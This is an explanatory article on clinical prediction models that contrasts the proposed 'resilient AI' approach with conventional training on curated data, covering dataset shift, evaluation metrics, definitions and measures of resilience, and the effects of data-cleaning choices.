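# Resilient artificial intelligence in clinical decision support, and how it differs from machine learning on curated data

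## How is a medical prediction model usually built?

A clinical decision support system is software that gives a clinician or a dispatcher information or advice about a particular patient. It may warn a doctor that two drugs interact badly, remind a nurse to measure a patient's blood glucose, or estimate how likely a newly admitted patient is to die in hospital. Such systems have existed since the 1970s. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) divides them into those that apply if-then rules written by experts and those that rely on machine learning or other statistical pattern recognition. A machine learning algorithm uses the records of past patients to find which combinations of facts tended to precede which outcomes.

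Patient records differ between hospitals, change over the years and have gaps. Developers usually clean the data before training and assume that the data the model receives in use will be equally clean. *Resilient Artificial Intelligence in Health* (Sáez, Ferri and García-Gómez, 2024) proposes an alternative called resilient AI, meaning systems that can adapt and react to unprecedented, uncertain or undesired situations, both in training and in use. It contrasts this with the conventional approach of training a model once on a curated dataset (one that people have selected, cleaned, coded uniformly and labelled) and then using it unchanged.

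### From record to advice

Building and using a model involves two phases, training and prediction. In training, an algorithm fits the model to past cases with known outcomes. In prediction, the fitted model takes the facts of a new case and returns an estimate. Those facts come from the electronic health record, which is the digital record that staff make during care, or from someone typing them in.

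One example is a model from *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model* (Brajer, Cozzi and colleagues, 2020) that estimates, at admission, an adult's risk of dying before discharge. The researchers first chose the patients. They included every adult with an admission order at Duke University's main hospital in North Carolina between October 2014 and December 2015, a total of 43,180 hospital stays. The choice of patients determines whom the model is for, so this one is of no use on a paediatric ward.

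The team used 57 items from the patient's record as inputs: 5 on demographics, 33 laboratory tests, 9 vital signs and 10 on medication. They included only what staff had recorded between the patient's arrival and the admission order, because a model that uses later information can perform very well in testing but be useless at the bedside, where that information is not yet available.

The outcome has to be something a computer can find in the record, and here it was a discharge code of "expired". This definition can be misleading because it counts a patient saved by intensive care as a survivor. Brajer and colleagues recall an earlier pneumonia model in which asthma appeared protective because doctors had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. The Duke team therefore warned clinicians not to use its model's scores to decide who gets an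 intensive-care bed.

Raw records then have to become a table with one row per stay and one column per input. *MLHOps* (Khattak, Subasri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of how to run machine learning in healthcare, lists the usual steps: correcting formats and errors, encoding text and other raw values as numbers, grouping measurements into time windows, rescaling them to a standard range, and imputation, which is filling in missing values with plausible ones. The Duke team condensed repeated measurements into their minimum, maximum, mean and variance and counted the medications of each type, which turned 57 items into 195 columns. It marked missing values as "NA" instead of imputing them so that the algorithm could use the gaps, since whether someone measured a patient's glucose may itself be informative.

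The team randomly selected 75% of the stays for training and set the other 25% aside. It fitted a gradient-boosting model to the training stays. This type of model adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the trees before it. The team then adjusted the raw outputs so that about one in ten patients with a predicted risk of 10% would die. Finally, it ran the finished model on the held-out stays and compared the predictions with the actual outcomes.

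After that test, developers who follow the conventional approach freeze the model, so that its internal numbers no longer change. In the most basic form of the handover, as Khattak and colleagues describe it, data scientists pass the trained model to engineers, who install it, and updates are rare. To install the model at Duke, the team had to match old names of data items to new ones, because many had changed since 2015. From February to April 2019, the model ran daily at five in the morning and scored 5,273 stays without showing anyone the results. For later use, the team designed a dashboard of risk scores and a one-page fact sheet in the style of an over-the-counter drug label. It planned to use the model first to find patients who might benefit from a palliative care consultation.

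To turn a predicted risk into advice, developers must also choose the threshold above which the system raises an alert. Brajer and colleagues calculated that, with 100 admissions a day, alerts at a predicted risk of 4% or more would flag about twelve patients a day, one or two of whom would die in hospital, and would catch 61% of all deaths. A threshold of 20% would reduce alerts to about two a day but catch only 29% of deaths.

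### Measuring performance

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. The researchers applied it to 894 women with a threshold of 10%. The model flagged 414 of the 434 women with a malignant tumour and missed 20. It also flagged 164 of the 460 women with a benign tumour and left 296 unflagged.

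| Measure | Meaning | Ovarian tumour model |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, or recall | Share of patients with the disease whom the model flags | 414 of 434, or 95% |
| Specificity | Share of patients without the disease whom the model does not flag | 296 of 460, or 64% |
| Precision, or positive predictive value | Share of flagged patients who have the disease | 414 of 578, or 72% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity | 0.82 |
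| Area under the curve (AUC) | Chance that a random patient with the disease gets a higher score than a random patient without it | 0.91 |
| Calibration, as observed-to-expected ratio | Actual cases divided by the number the model predicts | 1.23 |

Sensitivity and specificity group patients by their actual outcome, which nobody knows when the alert appears. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, which is closer to what a clinician wants to know. F1 is popular in machine learning, but Van Calster and colleagues advise against it because it ignores true negatives (patients correctly predicted not to have the event) and depends on which outcome counts as the event. In their example, counting benign rather than malignant tumours as the event lowers F1 from 0.82 to 0.76 for the same predictions.

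The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, and it needs no threshold. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking. Dividing every predicted risk by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, although the model would then rate every woman as low-risk. AUC therefore does not measure calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. The ovarian model ranked women well but underestimated their risk, as 23% more of them had cancer than it predicted. Another common summary of calibration is the calibration slope, which is ideally 1. A lower slope means that predictions are too high for patients at high risk and too low for those at low risk.

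### The assumption behind the held-out test

On the held-out quarter of its data the Duke model had an AUC of 0.87. Whether that figure predicts anything about next year's patients depends on an assumption. Write x for a patient's inputs, y for the outcome, and P(x, y) for how often each combination of the two occurs. The test result carries over to practice if

P_train(x, y) = P_use(x, y).

*Counterfactual Normalization* (Subbaswamy and Saria, 2018) states that classical supervised learning assumes training and test cases are drawn independently from one fixed distribution.

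A random split cannot test whether P_train equals P_use. If someone randomly splits one hospital's records, both parts follow P_train, even if the data differ at another hospital or in a later year. The test does detect overfitting, in which a model has learned chance patterns in its training cases that do not recur in other cases from the same source. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, write that researchers often mistake random splitting for a methodological strength, and they object to calling the two parts "independent". The practice is nonetheless common. Of 119 prediction-model studies in the systematic review *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models*, 54 split their data, 39 of them at random.

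Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, measured how much a random split can overstate a model's performance on later patients. They used MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital. Its publishers scramble the dates to protect privacy, so most researchers cannot sort the stays by year, but Nestor and colleagues obtained the real years. A random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) predicted death from raw record items with an AUC of 0.82 under a random split. When they tested it on each year after training it on all earlier years, the AUC averaged 0.76, and in the worst year it was 0.29 lower than in the first test year.

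The main cause was administrative. In 2008 the hospital replaced its record software, and heart rate, for instance, moved from item number 211 to item number 220045. The patients were much the same, but the columns that the model relied on had gone empty. (Grouping items by clinical meaning before training cut the largest drop to 0.06, which is a point in favour of curation.)

Researchers check the equation on data from later years (temporal validation) or from other places (external validation). The Duke model did well, with an AUC of 0.85 on the same hospital's patients in 2018, 0.89 and 0.84 at two community hospitals in the same health system, and 0.86 in the silent run. These results describe performance only at the times and places sampled. Collins and colleagues expect performance to vary across populations and periods, and conclude that nobody can prove a model is always valid.

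### Three kinds of dataset shift

Dataset shift is any difference between P_train and P_use. In *dashi*, a paper presenting a software library for studying such differences, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026) distinguish three forms of shift by which part of the distribution changes.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the risk for a patient with given inputs stays the same. This happens when a hospital begins to admit older people. In prior shift, the outcome rate, P(y), changes, but patients with the disease look as they did before, and so do patients without it. In winter, for example, there are more influenza cases, but each resembles a summer case. In concept shift, the relation between inputs and outcome, P(y|x), changes. After a new treatment arrives, for example, patients may survive with test results that used to predict death.

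Concept shift can also occur without any medical advance, as an example from Subbaswamy and Saria shows. Smoking raises the risk of meningitis and also causes heart disease, for which doctors prescribe beta blockers, drugs that lower blood pressure. If the record omits smoking, a model may learn a link between beta blockers and meningitis. The strength of that link depends on how readily local doctors prescribe beta blockers to smokers, so it can differ between hospitals even though the disease is the same.

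Prior shift is the easiest to work through with numbers. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and 10% of patients have the disease. Among 1,000 patients, 100 are ill and the model flags 80 of them. It also flags 90 of the 900 who are well. Precision is 80 out of 170, or 47%. Now let the share of ill patients fall to 2%. The model flags 16 of the 20 who are ill and 98 of the 980 who are well, and precision drops to 16 out of 114, or 14%. The general formula is

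precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)).

Nothing about the model has changed, and its sensitivity, specificity and AUC are all what they were. F1, which contains precision, falls from 0.59 to 0.24. Calibration suffers too. The fall in prevalence multiplies every patient's odds of disease by about 0.18, so a predicted risk of 30% that used to be correct now belongs to patients whose true risk is about 7%. (Strictly, then, P(y|x) moves in a prior shift as well.)

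Something similar happened on a smaller scale at Duke, where deaths fell from 3.0% to 1.6% of stays between the training period and the silent run. With the threshold set to catch 60% of deaths, precision fell from 12% to 8.5%, while the AUC barely changed. A clinician would have noticed only that more of the alerts were false. Fernández-Narro and colleagues use the term "silent failures" for cases where a system keeps making predictions, with no warning, after its statistical assumptions have stopped holding.

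### Why the approach became standard

The conventional approach is widely used because of its practical advantages, most of which appear in a recent study. In *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model*, Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita (2026) predict death in hospital for patients still in intensive care after 48 hours. They used a newer version of the Boston database, split it with a fixed random seed and published their code, so anyone with access to the data can recreate the same patient group and split.

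A shared dataset also lets researchers compare models directly. The team's neural network scored 0.007 to 0.011 AUC below gradient boosting, a much simpler method to apply, on the same stays. An earlier version of the network had seemed to beat the other models, partly because one of them, a logistic regression, was badly built and reached only 0.769. A properly built one reached about 0.887 in later test periods. Nestor and colleagues criticise random splits but call standardised datasets and tasks essential for measuring progress.

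Fixed data are also easy to audit. When Uddin and colleagues rechecked their inputs, they found that one was the total length of the intensive-care stay, which nobody knows until the patient leaves. Removing it lowered the AUC by about 0.02, but they made another change at the same time, so the effect of the removal alone is uncertain. Khattak and colleagues point out that dividing data preparation into small steps helps developers find such mistakes, because they can test each step separately and keep a version of its output.

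Freezing the model makes its failures easier to trace. The corrected network kept an AUC of about 0.90 in the Boston hospital's later years. In 205 other hospitals, its AUC fell to 0.81 and its calibration slope was 0.72, even after the team had recalibrated the model on Boston data. Since the model was the same in every test, the loss must have come from differences in the patients, the care or the records. If the model had been updating itself between tests, the updates could also have caused the loss.

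## What does "resilient AI" mean in medicine?

Resilient AI is a set of requirements for clinical decision support systems that developers could try to meet with almost any kind of model. Sáez and colleagues intend it to cover models from logistic regression to large language models. Under their definition, a resilient system can "automatically or semiautomatically adapt and react", both in training and in use, when a situation is unprecedented, uncertain or undesired. Each part of this definition adds a requirement, but some parts leave much unspecified.

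### The definition, phrase by phrase

Adaptation means using new information to change what the model has learned. Reaction means giving the user suitable information or a safer output in the current case, without changing the model. A mortality model adapts if it relearns the risks from recent patients after a hospital adopts a new treatment. A system reacts if it warns a doctor that a patient is unlike anyone in the training data. A reaction can help that patient, whereas adaptation requires data from earlier patients and helps only those who come later.

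"Automatically or semiautomatically" describes how much of the work people do. A fully automatic system acts without further input from the user, while a semiautomatic one requests some, such as a missing fact. Sáez and colleagues set no limit on the human share, so "semiautomatically" covers a wide range of systems. A frozen model whose owners receive an alert and retrain it by hand could arguably qualify.

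The paper does not define "unprecedented", "uncertain" and "undesired" separately, but its examples show roughly what each one covers. An unprecedented situation is one missing from the training data, such as the first wave of COVID-19. A situation can be uncertain because information is missing, or because patients who look the same in the record have had different outcomes. In the second case, no model can reduce its errors below a certain minimum. If 100 callers give identical answers and 10 of them are in mortal danger, any rule that uses only those answers must treat all 100 alike and will be wrong about at least 10. Undesired situations include implausible values, gaps in the record, and a model that works less well for one sex or ethnic group.

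The phrase "in training and in use" departs furthest from ordinary practice. Conventionally, people deal with faulty records before the algorithm processes them. Sáez and colleagues want the system to cope with raw records from the start, partly because some faults carry information. Their example is a patient with COVID-19 who reaches the emergency department so ill that staff send them straight to intensive care without the usual laboratory tests. The empty test fields then indicate severity, which is called informative missingness. Filling every gap with a typical value would erase that information.

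### Four blocks of requirements

Sáez and colleagues sort their requirements into four blocks, which they call training, prediction, production and regulation.

In training, the system should detect faults in its data and then discard, repair or learn from them. It should cope with differences between hospitals and years, mark the regions of the data where similar patients had different outcomes, and account for users' needs, such as how much worse a missed emergency is than a false alarm. The authors state, without citing a source, that manual data preparation generally makes up 80% of the cost of an AI project. If that is roughly right, it explains much of the appeal of automating the work.

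The prediction block concerns individual patients. Each output should come with an explanation and, where relevant, a measure of its uncertainty. The system should detect faulty inputs, flag missing facts that could change the answer, and show how similar patients fared. It should let the user compare a prediction based on local data with one based on data from many sites, and warn of possible violations of fundamental rights, such as discrimination. It should interrupt the user as little as possible.

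In production, meaning routine use after release, the system should keep checking its performance on the patients it serves and watch for dataset shift, breaches of data-quality rules and changes in diagnosis codes. It should be able to update itself when performance changes significantly, or before it does. Developers should also be able to add new clinical knowledge without rebuilding the whole model.

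The regulation block is addressed to lawmakers more than to developers. It calls for rules that let a system update itself, at least in some cases, without a new conformity assessment, and that specify which patient data it may use to do so. In return, the system would have to produce a clinically understandable justification for each change. The EU's AI Act already requires high-risk systems to be "resilient" to errors, but it lets their designers decide how. A developer cannot build a fully resilient system alone, because these rules are not part of the model.

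### The student who could not breathe

An example involving an emergency call illustrates the need for resilient AI. A professor rings a dispatch centre about a 20-year-old student who seems to be struggling to breathe. Staff enter the details, including that she has no known chronic respiratory disease, and an AI triage system confirms that the case is not life-threatening. The centre sends a basic life support ambulance, and the student dies on the way to hospital. An autopsy finds a pulmonary embolism, a clot blocking an artery in the lungs. She had recently started taking oral contraceptives, which can raise the risk of clots, but the system did not have this information.

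Sáez and colleagues ask whether the system should have reacted by warning that it was uncertain or requesting more information. They then suppose that a similar call had come in March 2020, and that the cause was a then-unknown effect of the new coronavirus. A model trained on pre-pandemic data could not have learned that pattern, so they ask whether it should have adapted to the most recent cases. They cite no source for the original case, so it can illustrate their proposal but does not show how often such deaths occur.

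In an imagined example of resilient AI, a European dispatch centre trains a system on ten years of raw records, including call transcripts, what ambulance crews did and found, and the eventual hospital diagnoses. During that time, the centre changed its software vendor and triage questions, and the hospital moved from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases. The neural network learns from the records in chronological batches, giving more weight to recent patterns. This is a form of continual learning, which means updating a model with successive batches of data while trying to keep what it learned before. The training software also flags operators whose records show a tendency to rate calls as too serious. It suggests a second model for women with heart problems for whom information is sparse, because the main model might miss their emergencies.

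When the call about the student arrives, this system classes it as highly uncertain and asks about drug use and recent anxiety attacks. If the caller cannot answer and the system has no access to the student's health record, it treats the case as life-threatening. Later, routine monitoring finds that the system performs worse for newborns and older adults, traces this to bacterial infections that resist several drugs, and suggests retraining on the new cases. Under updated rules, a document explaining the clinical reason for the change is enough to keep the system in use.

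The good outcome depends on the system giving this call a high uncertainty score, which the authors assume but do not test. Hindsight may also have shaped the questions. In ITACA's *Researchers from the UPV propose a resilient artificial intelligence model*, a news item from the authors' institute, the system no longer asks about drugs in general but about "medications, such as oral contraceptives".

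The following table sets the two approaches side by side, as Sáez and colleagues describe them.

| | Conventional approach | Resilient AI |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | A curated dataset | Raw records, in which the system flags faults and then repairs, discards or learns from them |
| Inputs in use | Developers assume the same consistency as in training | Developers expect gaps, errors and new patterns |
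| Model after release | Static | Changes with new data or knowledge, automatically or with human help |
| Response to doubt | The usual output | A warning, a question or a cautious fallback |
| What developers test | Performance on a quality-controlled dataset | Performance over time, across sites and across patient groups, along with data quality and dataset shift |

### Other meanings of the word

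Engineers were using the idea of resilience long before 2024. Fraunhofer IKS's *Understanding resilience* (2022), an article from a German research institute for safe software, traces it through ecology to the computer scientist Jean-Claude Laprie. In 2008 he defined resilience as "the persistence of dependability when facing changes", including changes that nobody could have foreseen. The article compares a resilient system to an ant colony that must change its behaviour to survive in a new habitat. On this view, resilience always involves adaptation, but developers can provide that adaptation by continually updating the software, just as well as the software can by adapting itself.

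The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a less demanding definition. Under its *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework that the agency is now revising, a system is resilient if it can withstand unexpected adverse events or changes in its environment or use, or if it can keep its functions and structure through change and "degrade safely and gracefully when this is necessary". A frozen model could meet this standard without learning anything if it degrades gracefully, for example by switching to a fixed rule for a patient whose input it cannot read. Sáez and colleagues would call that a reaction without adaptation.

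NIST defines robustness separately from resilience, as performing equally well when conditions vary. If a hospital replaces its record software, a model whose AUC stays at 0.85 is robust to the change. A model whose AUC drops to 0.70 and returns to 0.85 after retraining was not robust, but it recovered, and NIST elsewhere describes resilience as the ability to return to normal function. The two terms overlap, however. NIST also expects a robust system to limit harm to people in unexpected settings, which comes close to graceful degradation. *Quality Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, from 2022, includes shutting down when conditions exceed set limits as part of robustness.

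*Resilience-aware MLOps for AI-based medical diagnostic system* (Moskalenko and Kharchenko, 2024) treats robustness as one component of resilience. It describes a resilient diagnostic system as one that absorbs disturbances, degrades gracefully when it cannot absorb them, and adapts quickly to new ones. Graceful degradation means that designers have prepared an ordered set of less capable states in advance, such as handing the case to a person or switching to a simpler model that gives coarser answers.

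Moskalenko and Kharchenko consider disturbances such as dataset shift, faults in computer memory and adversarial attacks, in which someone misleads the model by altering an image too slightly for the eye to notice. Sáez and colleagues list security among their challenges but say little about memory faults or adversarial attacks. They give much more space to fairness and explanation, which are not among Moskalenko and Kharchenko's three features. Both groups would call a system resilient if it noticed an unfamiliar case, handed it over and later learned from it, but other systems could meet only one of the two definitions.

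Al-Horani and Tadesse (2026), in *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems*, apply the word "resilient" to the software together with its users, its procedures and the organisation around it, rather than to the model alone. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) applies it to the person who receives the advice. Researchers record the person's decision before and after the advice, and check whether wrong advice makes the person's judgement worse. A dispatcher who ignored the triage system and sent an advanced ambulance to the student would have been resilient in this sense, however brittle the software was.

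"Robustness" is no tidier. Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare*, sifted 8,585 search results down to 274 publications and found eight different things that authors meant by it. They counted 526 combinations of medical specialty, data type, model type and robustness concept. The most common meaning, in 27% of combinations, was tolerance of altered inputs, such as a blurred or rotated scan. The least common, at 3%, was tolerance of imbalanced data, where one outcome is rare. The other six were:

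- missing data
- errors in the outcome labels used for training
- the choice of input variables
- the choice of model and training settings
- new populations or care settings
- adversarial attacks

Calling a model "robust" therefore means little without naming the disturbance. A model that reads blurred X-rays well may still fail at another hospital. Research also covers images more than clinical data (167 of the 526 combinations versus 82), although admission and dispatch systems depend on clinical data. Balendran and colleagues found that robustness overlaps with fairness when researchers test a model on minority groups, with explanation when they check that it has not learned a spurious pattern, and with generalisation when they validate it externally. They also introduce robustness as the "resilience" of models to variations and perturbations, so the two words sometimes define each other.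 *AI-Enabled Digital Health Tool Implementation in Clinical Practice Settings*, a 2026 review, defines robustness more broadly still, including whether a tool takes account of a patient's culture.

### Measuring resilience

One way to make the idea precise is to plot performance over time and measure how much of it a disturbance costs. Moskalenko, Kharchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Resilience and Resilient Systems of Artificial Intelligence*, give a formula that combines the depth of the fall with the speed of recovery:

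R = (1 / |E|) × Σ over events in E of [ Σ C(t) / Σ C_nominal(t) ]

C(t) is actual performance at time t, and C_nominal(t) is what performance would have been without the disturbance. The inner sums run over a control period, which the evaluator bases on the usual interval between disturbances. E is the set of disturbances and |E| is their number, so R is an average over all of them, and it equals 1 if the system loses no performance.

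Suppose a single disturbance occurs in a control period of 20 weeks. Performance, as a share of its normal level, immediately falls from 1.0 to 0.7, then recovers linearly over 10 weeks. The loss is the area of a triangle, ½ × 0.3 × 10 = 1.5 performance-weeks. Undisturbed performance would total 20 performance-weeks, so R = 18.5 / 20 = 0.925. This assumes recovery starts immediately and nothing else goes wrong in the 20 weeks.

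The same score can describe very different histories:

| Course over 20 weeks | Lowest performance | R |
|---|---|---|
| Falls to 0.7, recovers steadily over 10 weeks | 0.7 | 0.925 |
| Falls to 0.4, recovers steadily over 5 weeks | 0.4 | 0.925 |
| Falls to 0.925 and stays there | 0.925 | 0.925 |
| Falls to 0.7, stays there for 4 weeks, then recovers over 10 weeks | 0.7 | 0.865 |

A hospital would care about the differences between the first three cases. The second may be the most dangerous for patients, because for a short time the system is badly wrong. The third never recovers by the standard that Moskalenko and colleagues apply in tests of adaptation, a return to at least 95% of earlier performance. The first reaches that mark after a little over eight weeks. The fourth shows how noticing the problem late makes the outcome worse. It is therefore better to report the depth of the fall and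 the recovery time alongside R, and the review lists both as separate indicators.

The result also depends on what C measures. If C is the AUC, a fall to 70% of normal would take the Duke mortality model from 0.87 to 0.61, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance. Most such measures also require known outcomes. A dispatch centre may wait days for a hospital diagnosis, so it may be able to calculate R only after harm has occurred.

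The formula does not work well for reactions such as withholding a prediction. Suppose a system sees 100 patients, withholds its prediction for 20 and is right about 72 of the other 80. Its accuracy is 72% if the withheld cases count as errors and 90% if they are excluded. Moskalenko and Kharchenko sensibly report both figures in their experiments, but neither measures whether withholding predictions helped the 20 patients, which depends on what the person or fallback rule did with their cases.

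Resilience can also compete with ordinary performance. In their review, Moskalenko and colleagues describe a proposal to choose a system's settings by maximising ηJ + (1 − η)R, where J is performance under normal conditions, R is resilience, and η is the designer's weight on J, between 0 and 1. A dispatch centre might reasonably choose a different η from a screening clinic. They conclude that there is still no generally accepted way to measure the resilience of AI.

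### Is it a new paradigm?

Sáez and colleagues call resilient AI "a new paradigm", but their definition is not specific enough to determine whether a given system qualifies. They do not specify how uncertain a prediction must be before the system asks a question, how far performance must fall before the system retrains, or how quickly it must recover. Al-Horani and Tadesse propose thresholds of this kind, such as a review when the AUC drops by more than 5% or the calibration slope deviates by more than 20%. They also use the population stability index, which measures how far an input's distribution has shifted. They would investigate when the index exceeds 0.1 and retrain when it exceeds 0.2.

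The index is the sum, across all categories, of the change in each category's share multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio of new share to old. If patients over 75 rise from 20% to 35% of admissions, the index is about 0.12, which is high enough to warrant an investigation. At 41% it passes 0.2, and the hospital must retrain the model under the rule, even if the model still predicts well for patients of every age. Al-Horani and Tadesse propose these thresholds and tell hospitals to adjust them to their own patients and tolerance of risk. A hospital can apply such a rule and change it if it proves too sensitive, but the 2024 definition contains no comparable rule to test and correct.

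The definition also leaves unclear whether a system must both adapt and react. It joins the two verbs with "and", but in discussing regulation the authors write that "at the simplest level" resilient AI could stop or warn the user. A frozen model that reliably warns the user would meet that looser standard, but not the strict one requiring both, which few systems in hospitals would meet.

The term is also difficult to use because it combines explanation, fairness and data quality. These all matter, but a system can achieve one without the others. A model may explain its predictions clearly and still go out of date, or adapt quickly to the average patient while getting worse for a minority. If all of these goals count as resilience, a study that finds a benefit from one has not shown a benefit from resilient AI as a whole.

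The conventional side of the comparison is simplified too. The qualifiers "generally" and "typically" are fair, since many models are published after testing only on a random split of the data. But careful developers were already doing many of the things in the right-hand column. In work published in 2020, the Duke team tested its model on later patients and at other hospitals, and treated missing values as information. Moskalenko and Kharchenko include performance monitoring among the four basic stages of conventional practice. Recalibration, which adjusts a model's output probabilities to current outcomes without relearning the rest, is another established remedy. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, had already compared methods for protecting clinical models against change over time.

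Resilient AI can also involve curating data, so the two approaches overlap. Sáez and colleagues conclude that AI should be resilient to the nature of health data, and that people should not modify the data artificially to suit the AI. Yet they recommend discarding faulty cases, imputing missing values and correcting implausible inputs automatically. Much of what they propose replaces manual curation before training with curation by software that records its changes.

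The best reply is that the value lies in requiring all these functions together, throughout a system's life. The paper describes most of the methods as already available. In the student's case, an uncertainty score would have been useless without a question to ask or a fallback rule. Monitoring likewise achieves little if nobody has permission to retrain the model. The wider literature also suggests that developers neglect the later stages. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review of reviews, cites an analysis of frameworks for introducing AI into care, in which 84% dealt with planning but only 24% with improvement after deployment. It finds that experts widely recommend monitoring but have not settled the thresholds for action, the frequency of review or who is responsible, so the missing numbers are a weakness of the whole field.

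Combining the functions is difficult, however. Moskalenko and colleagues found that researchers rarely study more than one kind of disturbance at a time, and that remedies can conflict. In one study they cite, training a network to resist adversarial attacks made it more tolerant of noisy data but less tolerant of hardware faults. In another, adjusting a model to new data without outcome labels made it easier to deceive. A call to consider everything together is useful, but it does not establish that one system can have all the desired properties at once. For now, resilient AI is better described as a research agenda than as a paradigm, and the paper's title includes the phrase "synthesis and research agenda".

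Other researchers have made little use of the definition. The journal's page for Sáez and colleagues lists 40 citing works: 32 journal articles, six books and two conference papers. Only one of the articles has "resilient artificial intelligence" in its title, and it concerns an art therapy platform for older people cared for at home. Three of the articles come from Sáez and colleagues' own group. One of these, *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2025), cites the 2024 paper only for the point that health data change over time, and uses "resilient" near the end as general praise. *AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Daly, Delen and colleagues, 2026), a review from outside the group, is framed around access to good data and does not use the term in its abstract or introduction.

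This small sample of two papers and a list of titles suggests that people cite the work more for the problem it describes than for the concept it proposes. Work with the same aim also goes by other names. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) presents "durable clinical AI", a method that uses past and current data to construct difficult future scenarios and trains a model to predict suicide risk well under the worst of them. Sáez and colleagues also want systems to anticipate change rather than lag behind it. In NIST's vocabulary, though, a model that maintains its performance because its makers prepared it in advance is robust rather than resilient.

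## What is gained and lost when data are cleaned?

Cleaning a dataset means deciding which oddities are mistakes. Some clearly are, such as the "test patients" that hospital staff use to try out new software and the "ghost" admissions left over from a change of vendor, both described in *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (2025), a guide for developers. Other oddities reflect something true about a patient, and deleting them leaves a model with less to learn from.

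### Dropping incomplete records

Many algorithms need a value in every column, so the easiest way to handle a record with gaps is to delete it. Deletion also removes people who get most of their care elsewhere, whose later illnesses the hospital may never record. Deletion is risky because the gaps may be related to the outcome.

Suppose developers want to use a blood test to help predict deaths among 1,000 patients admitted to a hospital. Two hundred patients are too ill to wait for the test and go straight to intensive care, and 80 of them (40%) die. The other 800 have the test, and 80 of them (10%) die. True mortality is 16%, but deleting the incomplete records removes all 200 of the sickest patients and half of the deaths, so mortality appears to be 10%. A held-out test set will not reveal this error if it comes from the same cleaned table.

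Real filters can have a similar effect. *Beyond the Model* (Subedar, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) examines eleven cleaning rules for intensive-care records. One rule deletes a patient's record if all seven vital signs are missing for two hours in a row. The monitoring may have failed, or staff may have disconnected the patient for an operation.

Completeness rules can also over-represent sick patients, whose records tend to contain more data. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Those with severe, life-threatening disease had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy patients, and medication orders on nearly seven times as many. Developers can check for either bias by comparing the outcomes of the patients they drop with those of the patients they keep.

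### Filling in missing values

Imputation keeps untested patients in the dataset, but the filled-in values usually come from patients who were tested. Suppose a model is trained on the 800 tested patients and then given a typical test result for each of the 200 untested patients. If it has no other information, it will predict a risk of about 10% for each of them, which amounts to 20 deaths instead of 80.

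A simple remedy is to add an input that equals 1 when the test is missing and 0 otherwise. The model can then learn a risk of 40% for untested patients and 10% for tested ones, which restores the overall 16%. (The "NA" marks in the Duke mortality model served the same purpose.)

However, this input describes what staff did, and staff can change their habits. Suppose the hospital buys bedside analysers, so that even the sickest patients get the test. To save money, it stops testing 200 of its healthiest patients, of whom only 2% die. The patients are the same as before and 160 of them still die, but the model's predictions are now badly wrong:

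| | Patients | Predicted deaths | Actual deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old habits, test missing | 200 | 80 | 80 |
| Old habits, test done | 800 | 80 | 80 |
| New habits, test missing | 200 | 80 | 4 |
| New habits, test done | 800 | 80 | 156 |

The model still predicts 160 deaths in total, so its observed-to-expected ratio is a perfect 1.0. But if "test missing" is its only input, its AUC falls from 0.68 to 0.40, which is worse than chance. This is concept shift, because the same input is now associated with a different risk.

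Introducing a model can itself cause such a change. *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods* (2025) gives the example of staff making more effort to collect a seldom-measured predictor after a model showed that it was important.

In the simulations in *Imputation and Missing Indicators for handling missing data* (2022), inputs that flag missing values improved predictions in some cases but worsened them when the gaps depended on the outcome itself. The simulations assumed that the reasons for missing data stayed the same after development, so they did not test the problem in the table. They also supported leaving the patient's outcome out of imputation during development if a hospital will impute values in use, because the outcome is not known at the bedside.

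### Removing outliers

Sensor faults and typing errors produce impossible values, such as an oxygen saturation above 100%, and a few of these can distort an average. Limits on accepted values can remove them, but the limits are hard to set. Subedar and colleagues accept heart rates of up to 600 beats per minute because the rate can reach 500 in ventricular fibrillation, a lethal disturbance of heart rhythm. A limit of 220 would delete the readings of patients in the greatest danger, even though it would look reasonable on most wards.

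Subedar and colleagues applied each filter separately to records of the first 24 hours after admission. They trained random forests to predict whether patients would die in hospital and whether they would stay in intensive care for more than three days, then compared the results with those from unfiltered data. They report that a filter can improve one prediction and worsen the other. If so, no single cleaned version of a dataset is best for every purpose, and two studies that clean the same database differently may not be comparable.

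If a researcher fixes every error in the training data by hand but no software can repeat those fixes in the hospital, the model learns from accurate values and then receives faulty ones. The 2025 guide therefore advises against correcting every error.

### Merging codes

Two hospitals may record the same disease under different codes, and one hospital may change its codes over time, as the Boston hospital did with heart rate. Each code then has entries from only some hospitals or years. *The CRITICAL Records Integrated Standardization Pipeline (CRISP)* (2025) maps codes from many institutions to one vocabulary, so that a model can learn from all the cases.

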